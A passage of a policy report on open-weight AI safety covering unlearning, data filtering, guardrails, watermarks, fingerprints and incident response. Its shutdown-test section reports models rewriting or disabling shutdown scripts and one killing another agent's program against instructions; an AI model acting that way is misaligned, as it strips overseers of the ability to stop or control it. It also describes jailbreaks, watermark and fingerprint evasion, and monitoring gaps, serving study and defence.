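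### Why unlearning is shallow

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that already has a finished model. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge after training. One common method trains the model to do badly on the unwanted subject and well on everything else. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the model processes text on the unwanted subject.

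After unlearning, a model can appear to lack knowledge of a subject and still relearn it within dozens or hundreds of training steps. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain this. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best result unlearning could achieve if judged by outputs alone. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

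They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The difference therefore came from what the earlier network's weights still contained, which behavioural tests had not revealed.

### Distillation as a remedy

This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and developers already use it to make small versions of large models that are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning and then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new model learned the behaviour it was shown but little of the hidden knowledge. In some tests it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

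Distilling into a completely fresh network costs a lot, so they also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly damages the old weights:

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) × *θ*(unlearned) + *α* × *β* × *N*

*θ* stands for the weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. With *α* at 0 nothing changes, and with both *α* and *β* at 1 the network starts from scratch. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned one. Raising *α* makes the knowledge harder to recover but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

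Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting multiplication while keeping addition. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, UNDO slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the original model. That could well be right, but testing it would take a much larger budget.

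The method seems most useful to a company that keeps a large model on its servers and publishes a small one distilled from it. That company is already paying for distillation, so unlearning the dangerous subjects first would add little cost.

### Newer methods and larger models

The 2026 studies mostly use smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to remove, so several studies target ordinary medical knowledge instead and check that the model still knows biology.

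Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A history article with one medical paragraph can then stay in the data without that paragraph. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To do equally well on medical text, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing used to train the largest document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used for the largest token-filtered model. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

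Token filtering made refusals easier to train, even though removing material on a subject might make a model worse at recognising questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

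Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the text, and used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers:

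| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did, with almost no change in how well it predicted general text. The model lost some biology knowledge, though less than it did with unlearning.

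The result in the first row is less reassuring. A filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. But the first study measured how well the model predicted the next word of medical papers, and *Deep Ignorance* measured how well its models answered expert questions. Predicting the next word depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering an expert question takes specific facts. Rathi and Radford used the same measure as Glarou and Jaggi, and document filtering had only a small advantage over unlearning in their tests too. A claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies the test used to decide when the knowledge had come back.

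A developer might also want to give vetted users a version that keeps the dangerous knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models in which separate modules learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed most of what the model knew about that subject, and the remaining model resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well as a model trained on filtered data. With one training run, an open-weight developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for approved laboratories.

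Roland and colleagues tested filtering on models of up to 5 billion parameters and found, as Rathi and Radford did, that its effect grew with model size. Those models are a small fraction of the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. The trend may continue, but larger models also learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses could do more damage.

### Biology, hacking and behaviour

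Filtering should work best when a danger depends on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like this. A model can learn to write, program and explain school biology without reading how researchers made a virus spread more easily.

Even in biology, it matters whether the attacker can get the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but most of the sequences are in public databases,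 so the attacker doesn't have to pay an expert to write training data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the most dangerous data or to the models themselves.

Hacking is harder to filter out because it is mostly a skill built from ordinary programming. An attacker has to read a program's code, work out how it handles memory and notice where it goes wrong, and a good programmer does the same when fixing it. A filter strict enough to remove that ability would probably ruin the model for software work. Removing only explicit attack guides would leave most of the skill in place.

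*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes labelling dangerous passages in training data so that the model treats them differently. For biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents on harmless security topics, because the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions.

GLM-5.3 suggests the same thing, since Z.ai attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2, including at building attacks, to training after the pretraining stage. Z.ai called the cyber capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which Noze quotes. Pretraining filters act before any of that later training. The example doesn't prove that filtering would have failed, since the base model was presumably trained on plenty of security material. To find out, someone would have to give a filtered and an unfiltered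 base model the same later training and compare them. Roland and colleagues did remove cybersecurity as a module, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer.

Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their models before open release. They could leave out training tasks that reward building attacks, but that may not be enough if hacking skill comes from general coding practice.

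Filtering has also worked poorly for controlling behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, so it can do either without having seen examples, and may even need examples to learn what to avoid. If they are right, filtering is unlikely to do much to stop a model from deceiving its users or resisting correction, since these are also tendencies more than knowledge.

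### Released models that use filtering

Developers of biological models have been the most specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes missing from its training data, which improved some of its abilities with dangerous viruses. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* presents BioRiskEval, a set of tests that also check, without retraining such models, whether they still contain dangerous knowledge.

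Developers of general language models disclose much less. The UK AI Security Institute rates curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight safety, and notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

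In the best-known large example, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the filter was ineffective, citing OpenAI's own study. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI removed, so they can't tell whether the filter was too weak or the method works less well in a model that size. OpenAI also gave the model a browser for its biology tests, which may have made up for some of the missing knowledge. In July 2026, Thinking Machines still described reducing dangerous knowledge through data curation or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

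Secrecy about filters creates a different problem, because the same tools can remove any kind of content. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that keyword filters can delete particular facts or historical events and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Users of an open model can restore what a filter removed, but only if they notice it is missing.

A developer can answer much of this objection without publishing a guide to dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models trained with and without filtering. They also described the kinds of text they removed, but kept the documents private. Companies with commercial models may not want to share that much, but they could at least name the subjects they filtered, say what share of the data they removed, and report the model's scores before and after an attempt to retrain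 it on those subjects.

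## Filters and misuse monitoring

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters and monitoring around its hosted version do not come with them. Willing deployers can rebuild much of this protection, and several developers publish tools to help them, but nobody can make an attacker use those tools.

### How a company guards a hosted model

Hosts filter answers as well as questions, because a harmless-looking question can produce a dangerous reply. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes two ways to build these filters, also called classifiers. A company can fine-tune a model to label content as safe or unsafe, or instruct a general-purpose model to act as a judge.

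Software can also search the company's logs for patterns across many requests, such as a customer asking about one step of a dangerous procedure each day. If the pattern looks serious enough, staff can restrict or ban the account.

Agents need another kind of monitor. It follows the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and sometimes its written reasoning, and it can stop the agent before a harmful step. The monitor is useful even when the customer is honest, because an agent may do damage that nobody asked for.

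| Component | What it does on the server | What happens when the weights leave |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Blocks harmful requests | Stays behind |
| Output classifier | Blocks harmful answers | Stays behind |
| Logs | Record what each account asks and receives | Stay behind, with no entries for local use |
| Detection across requests | Finds patterns that a single request wouldn't reveal | Stays behind, and has no local data to search |
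| Account action | Restricts or bans a customer | Stays behind, and can't touch a local copy |
| Agent monitor | Checks actions and stops harmful ones | Stays behind, so the deployer has to build another |

Refusal training does travel with the weights, but users can remove it.

A company needs more than a filter because most flagged requests may be harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in 106 flagged requests is harmful, so the company couldn't reasonably ban everyone who triggers an alert.

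Repeated alerts on one account are much more informative than a single alert. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 45 rewordings has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But the filter will block about 43 of those attempts, and they will be logged under the same account. Someone who downloads the model and runs the same filter at home can try as many rewordings as they like without anyone noticing.

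Filters have become fairly good at recognising plainly harmful content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 of them from 17 developers. The best specialised filters and the best general-purpose models both caught 93–96% of harmful content, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster. General-purpose models did better on most of the jailbreak tests, but the closed frontier ones cost ten to a hundred times as much to run.

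These figures probably overstate how well the filters work, because Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of their tests of harmful content. They also left out loss of control, which they consider outside a content filter's job. A company could therefore have an excellent filter and still lack any real oversight of its agents.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much protection stays on the server. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested the same open-weight model with and without guardrails, the protections added around it.

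DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI for a fee that the two companies agreed in advance and that didn't depend on the results. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, although a consultancy always has some reason to keep a client happy. Concordia had also written a risk framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison.

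DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, about fifteen weeks before the results came out. Tencent, by contrast, had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the 84-page assessment contains 36 evaluations: 16 of the model's abilities, 13 of its tendencies and seven of its resistance to attack. Concordia ran the same comparisons on the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

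All the testing was black-box, meaning the testers sent requests through an API and studied the responses without examining or changing the weights. The runs without guardrails were therefore not worst-case evaluations.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it examined. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. It had extensive knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model in that area. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it showed limited ability to copy or improve itself.

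When the testers used jailbreaks adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area that gained least, they recovered less than half of the points lost to the attacks.

Even so, the results were better than those for the April version. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the April version's built-in safeguards had failed almost completely. Concordia AI found that with guardrails on, the August model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

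#### The shutdown tests

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would switch it off at the end. With no malicious user involved, the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one run without guardrails, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

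Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised that it was in a test, and Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. Recognising the test might have made the model behave better than it would in real work, or worse if it treated the script as part of a puzzle. The comparison between 40% and 12% is more trustworthy than either rate alone if the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

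Explicitly instructing the model takes less work and may help even more. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through its public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, when warned of imminent shutdown, disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but did so in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

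This is a different model in a different test, and it also often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. But anyone deploying a model can write an instruction like that, whether the model runs on DeepSeek's servers or their own. Of the safeguards in either study, it may transfer most easily, at least to people who want the model to behave safely.

Instructions don't always work, though. During a long task, the same model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite having been told not to interfere with it.

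### Who can monitor whom

After an open release, responsibility for filtering and monitoring falls on whoever runs each copy.

| Where the model runs | Who can monitor its use | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Whatever its logs contain |
| Another company's hosting service | The host, and any business whose product uses it | Only what the host shares |
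| A company's own servers | That company | Only what the company reports |
| A private computer | Its user | Nothing, unless the user reports it |

A developer that publishes weights often hosts the model too, and can guard that service as well as a closed developer could. DeepSeek, for example, has guardrails on its hosted service.

Third-party hosts handle a lot of traffic. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and deployers as the main controls left after an open release.

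Hosts can see what users write, but often can't tell which user wrote it. If a business builds a chatbot on a hosted model, its thousands of users may all reach the host through one account, and the business is the one that can tell them apart. Catching someone who spreads a harmful task over many conversations may therefore require information from both the host and the business, and the host can't ban that person without the business's help.

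Hosts also compete for customers. Strict filters cost money and block some legitimate work, so a host that drops them can offer a cheaper and less restrictive service with the same model. Without a common minimum standard, the customers most in need of monitoring will tend to end up with the hosts that monitor least.

### What companies must rebuild for their own agents

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes over the developer's job of watching what it does. For a chatbot that summarises internal documents, a content filter and some logging may be enough. For an agent with access to email, code or payments, the company should have at least:

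- a way to stop the agent from a machine that the agent can't change, since an off switch it can edit is of limited use;
- clear instructions to accept shutdown and leave other programs alone;
- limits on the files, accounts and tools it can reach;
- a record of its actions that it can't alter;
- a monitor that considers the whole sequence of actions;
- human approval before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money.

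The monitor is probably the hardest of these to get right, because actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, emailing a spreadsheet is harmless unless the agent has already pasted customer records into it. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests protections for company agents against such risks. On its main risk measure, where lower is better, an agent with no protection scored 0.96. Adding Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful text, lowered the score only to 0.85. GuardAgent, which reasons about the agent's sequence of actions, lowered it to 0.20.

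In tests on agents that control robots, monitors also helped but left considerable risk. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes an agent that planned its actions with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. Without a guardrail, about 42% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome under five kinds of jailbreak. The best guardrail cut this to 15%.

Deployers could do this work better if developers told them more. Tse and colleagues recommend that model cards disclose whether the model uses extended internal reasoning, whether the safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or just the final output, and what risk remains. Deployers would then know which of the developer's test results depended on a monitor they don't have. They should still run their own tests, and repeat them after fine-tuning the model or giving it new tools.

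### The case for unmonitored local use

Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computer, and this benefits most users. A doctor can ask about a patient, or a lawyer about a client, without sending the details to another company, whose logs could be stolen or obtained with a court order.

Monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, the filter flags nearly 10,000 harmless requests a day, and an employee may read some of them. Questions about poisons, suicide or extremist groups often come from novelists, worried parents and researchers, who may stop asking if they expect a stranger to see the conversation.

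Criminals who run a model on their own machines get the same privacy as other users. Monitoring them would mean inspecting what everyone else runs too, which seems far out of proportion for models of ordinary ability. If a model is so dangerous that nobody should use it unobserved, that is a strong reason to withhold its weights.

### Guard models that people can download

A developer can publish filters with its model or separately. One such filter is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes these as open-weight models that classify content according to a policy. The deployer writes the policy, so a hospital can allow questions about lethal doses that a homework service would block.

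*TRACE* (2026) lists 13 downloadable guard models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. Four of them accept risk categories that the user defines, two explain their decisions, and only the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard does both. Smaller filters are cheaper to run on every message, which matters to a company that already struggles to afford the hardware for its main model.

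Self-hosting companies don't have access to everything the leading developers use. For example, Anthropic doesn't offer its Constitutional Classifiers as a separate product, so Waibl and colleagues couldn't include them in their comparison. Still, the high detection rates in that comparison suggest that a company can filter obvious misuse fairly well without them. It could also use a second copy of its own open-weight model to judge requests, though this would take more computing.

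None of this constrains someone who wants harmful output. Waibl and colleagues, for example, used an uncensored copy of GLM-4.7-Flash to invent scenarios for some of the jailbreaks in their test material, so they had no need to get past a filter.

Encryption or special hardware might one day force users to keep a filter on, by letting the model run only after an authorised check. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier-sized model. Requiring such a check would also take away much of the independence that makes people want open weights.

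### Watermarks in the text a model writes

A developer that can't see how people use its model may still be able to recognise the model's output if it carries a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. A typical watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two groups and makes words from one group slightly more likely to appear. A reader won't notice the difference, but it becomes detectable over a few hundred words.

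Hosted services can apply a watermark as the model chooses each word. Someone running the weights can skip that step, so the developer of an open model has to build the watermark into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that such a watermark must survive the changes users routinely make: compressing the model, deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model and fine-tuning it. They tested the existing methods, and none survived all four.

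One of those methods, Unremovable, adds a component that current models don't normally have, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a user can simply disable it.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, instead alter the model's final layer, which turns its internal activity into scores for each possible next word. The alteration favours different words in different contexts, but similar ones when the meaning is similar, so that the pattern can outlast a paraphrase. To check a text of *T* tokens, the developer calculates

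score = (1/*T*) × Σ log(*p*ₘ / *p*ₒ)

where *p*ₘ is the probability that the marked model gives to each token and *p*ₒ is the probability from the original, unmarked model. A high average means that the text fits the marked model suspiciously well.

The table shows the share of marked texts that each method detected on Llama-2-7B, when the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts.

| Condition | OpenStamp | Unremovable |
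|---|---|---|
| No changes | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 100% | 99.4% |
| Another model paraphrased the text | 90.7% | 72.4% |
| After instruction fine-tuning, news-style text | 100% | 96.5% |
| After instruction fine-tuning, replies to instructions | 69.9% | 70.7% |

The last row matters most for chatbots. Fine-tuning on a common set of instructions, without trying to remove the watermark, left it undetected in about three in ten replies. Fine-tuning meant to remove the watermark weakened every method further, though OpenStamp lasted longest. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a method that left the watermark easier to detect in a merged model than in either of the fine-tuned models that went into it.

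OpenStamp also works only if the developer keeps the unmarked weights secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark. It therefore can't help with models whose unmarked weights are already public. A false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for many uses, because a website that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that produced a text, not the person who used it. A company that hosts a model can match a suspicious text to an account in its logs, but a developer has no such logs for downloaded copies.

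### Fingerprints and model-sharing sites

According to *iSeal* (2025), a fingerprint identifies the model itself, whereas a watermark marks its output. To fingerprint a model, the developer might train it to give an odd answer to a secret question. If the developer suspects that a company is secretly running the model, it can ask that company's service the question and check for the odd answer.

This can work against careless copying. In 2024, people used such questions to show that a model called Llama3-V was an uncredited copy of another open model, and its publishers withdrew it. The method has worked poorly against determined opponents. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could evade most or all of the checks in each of ten schemes while keeping the model useful.

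When someone uploads a modified model publicly, investigators can compare the weights directly, so they don't need a secret question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from weights alone. A site such as Hugging Face could use these methods to find descendants of a model with a known fault and warn the people who published them. It could also detect when an uploader has dropped the original licence's restrictions, which Tse and colleagues say happens with modified copies.

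Hosting sites still have trouble finding and removing models that break their rules. Many uploaders of models stripped of their safeguards advertise them with words such as "uncensored", but searching only for such labels would miss models uploaded without them. Testing every upload would be expensive, especially if the site also had to retrain each model to see what it could do. Sites can count downloads but can't see what happens to a model afterwards.

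Developers have to rely on indirect evidence of what people may be doing with downloaded models. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, which closed developers describe in their threat reports. A developer that hosts its own open model has a closer comparison, because it can see what people attempt with the same weights. The sample is biased, since the most careful attackers will avoid any service that keeps logs. But DeepSeek or Z.ai could use what it learns from its hosted service to publish better filters, which every company that runs its models could install.

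## Responding to incidents without a recall

When a company finds a serious problem with a hosted model, it can restrict, repair or withdraw the model for everyone. A developer that has published the weights can do this only on its own service. It can still warn people and offer a corrected version. This works fairly well for faults that users want fixed but does almost nothing against deliberate misuse, so most defenses against misuse have to be in place before the weights are released.

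### How a company corrects a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI. They expected some dangers to appear only after launch, because testers miss things and because users find ways to get more out of an old model. They therefore wanted companies to prepare five kinds of restriction in advance:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
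- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing features, such as fine-tuning or the ability to handle long inputs;
- forbidding high-stakes uses;
- shutting the model down.

Suppose a customer gets a hosted model to help design a dangerous pathogen. The company's monitoring flags the conversation and staff confirm the danger is real. They contain the problem by closing the account and perhaps limiting the service to approved customers for a while. Then they fix the cause by retraining the model, adding a filter or going back to an earlier version, and check that the fix hasn't created new faults. They notify customers, starting with those whose safety depends on the service, and tell the government and other developers if the same problem could affect them. Finally, they work out why their tests missed the problem.

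Containment can fail even when the company controls the model. If a customer has already circulated a pathogen design, closing their account won't contain it, though fixing the model still stops the next customer from getting one.

The speed of a response depends on who has authority to act. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, and the security team shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

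Companies may also be reluctant to use this power. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days, but few businesses depended on either. Switching off a model that runs inside other companies' products could do real damage and send customers to a competitor. Central control can also spread a fault. Users received the version of GPT-4o that flattered them through an update they hadn't chosen, whereas someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version.

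### Which steps remain after publication

O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". They are right about the restrictions, but other parts of the process still partly apply to open models.

Detection is slower and less complete once weights are released. The developer still has logs from its own service, and it may hear from researchers, victims or journalists. De Gregorio points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open model, because attackers can disable watermarks and keep their activity unrecorded. The developer may therefore never learn that its model was involved.

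After releasing a model's weights, a developer can contain an incident only on its own service, unless other hosts agree to help. It has no complete list of users, so it must notify them through a public announcement. Learning from the incident is least affected, because the developer can still change any model it hasn't released.

Even companies that want a corrected model may take weeks to install it, because they have to test the new version and repeat any fine-tuning they did on the old one.

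Galactica shows the limits of a partial withdrawal. Meta took down the public demonstration but left the published weights available to researchers.

### An illustrative example

Suppose attackers use a new model to cause one unit of harm a week (all figures here are invented). If a company hosts the model and stops the misuse after four weeks, the total harm is 4 units. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for forty weeks, until defences catch up, the total is 40 units.

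total harm = harm per week × weeks until it stops

The model is equally dangerous in any given week, so the 36-unit difference comes entirely from how long the harm lasts. This assumes that the host notices the harm quickly. If noticing took twenty weeks, the hosted model would cause 20 units of harm, and being able to withdraw it would have prevented much less.

The answer also depends on what attackers could get elsewhere and how much defenders gain from the model. The table gives the net harm compared with never releasing the model, and a minus sign means the release did more good than harm.

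| Assumption | Hosted, stopped after 4 weeks | Public weights, useful for 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative, no benefit to defenders | 4 | 40 |
| An equally useful open model already exists | 0 | 0 |
| An equally useful open model appears after 10 weeks | 4 | 10 |
| Defenders use the model to prevent 0.4 units a week | 2.4 | 24 |
| Defenders use the model to prevent 1.5 units a week | −2 | −20 |

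If defenders gain more than attackers, withdrawing the model does harm, because they lose it too.

The last row is probably too optimistic about the early weeks, since attackers can use a model immediately while defenders have to write patches and get people to install them. If the same benefit to defenders began only after ten weeks, public release would prevent a net 5 units of harm, but if it began after twenty weeks, release would cause a net 10 units.

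There is some evidence for such a delay. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent fails or breaks something, while a bank's defensive agent could take down the bank's own payment system.

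### What became of withdrawn models

Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew them within about a day, saying they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing. Other people had already copied the files, and the Apache 2.0 licence allowed them to share the copies. Even the largest version, at about 280 GB, was small enough to copy.

Runway deleted its widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face in August 2024. Researchers at Stanford had found child sexual abuse images in the model's training dataset and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safety measures. Runway did not publicly explain the deletion. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, but another account posted a mirror, so users only had to change the address.

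Artex is a hacking program that directs an AI model through an attack. It contains no model weights, but removing copies of it poses a similar problem. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Artex's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub after criminals began using it. The FBI found that it kept spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition.

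ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of the 8,427 panels, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the developer removed the program on 8 October. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and news coverage may have attracted new users. The removal didn't stop the spread, but the count doesn't show what would have happened without the removal.

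Outsiders can also correct an open model without the developer's agreement. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Customers of a hosted model have to wait for its developer to make such a change. But DeepSeek's original remained available, so only businesses that knew about the new version and chose it got the correction.

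### What the developer can still do

The developer should repair its own hosted service first, since it can do that as quickly as any closed developer. It should then turn to the other companies that host the model, which may carry much of its traffic. O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers to agree with downstream users in advance on which restrictions the developer may impose. An open-weight developer could make similar agreements with large hosts, for example that they will pause a model for a few days when the developer reports a serious fault. Without such an agreement, a developer that released the model under a permissive licence such as MIT has no right under that licence to demand a pause.

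The developer can then publish a corrected version, explain what changed, and report test results for both versions. If it also publishes the training examples used for the fix, companies with their own fine-tuned copies can try the same fix on them. The developer still needs to run a new worst-case evaluation, because it can't recall the corrected weights either.

How a developer should warn people depends on the fault. If the model encourages self-harm, the developer should announce this at once so that deployers can switch it off. If the developer has found a new way to hijack agents that run on the model, a full public description would help attackers before anyone had time to respond, so it is better to tell the main hosts privately, give them a few days to add a filter, and then tell everyone else.

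Asking websites to remove faulty copies is worth doing because it stops some people from downloading them by accident, but the cases above suggest it won't stop anyone who really wants the model.

Beyond making any reports the law requires, sharing what it knows may be the most useful thing a developer can do about misuse. De Gregorio calls for governments and companies to quickly exchange information on AI-driven attacks. A developer can contribute the prompts it has seen attackers use on its hosted service and the tests that reveal the dangerous ability. Open weights help because any security team can study the model the attackers have. In another scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a stronger hosted one. The company that runs the hosted model obtains a copy of the leaked model and trains its detectors against it.

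The developer can also delay or change its next release. If attackers switch to newer, better models, this may prevent more harm than trying to recover copies of the old one.

### Attacks that investigators have seen

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three NCSC officials described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs like Artex that security teams had built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the officials said these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", had made attackers faster and more persistent at low cost.

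That claim covers both open and closed models, because API resellers sell illicit access to hosted ones. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many of the attacks used open models. The officials didn't credit the models with discovering new kinds of attack. They said none of the weaknesses were new, and considered nearly everything they had seen preventable with good security practice.

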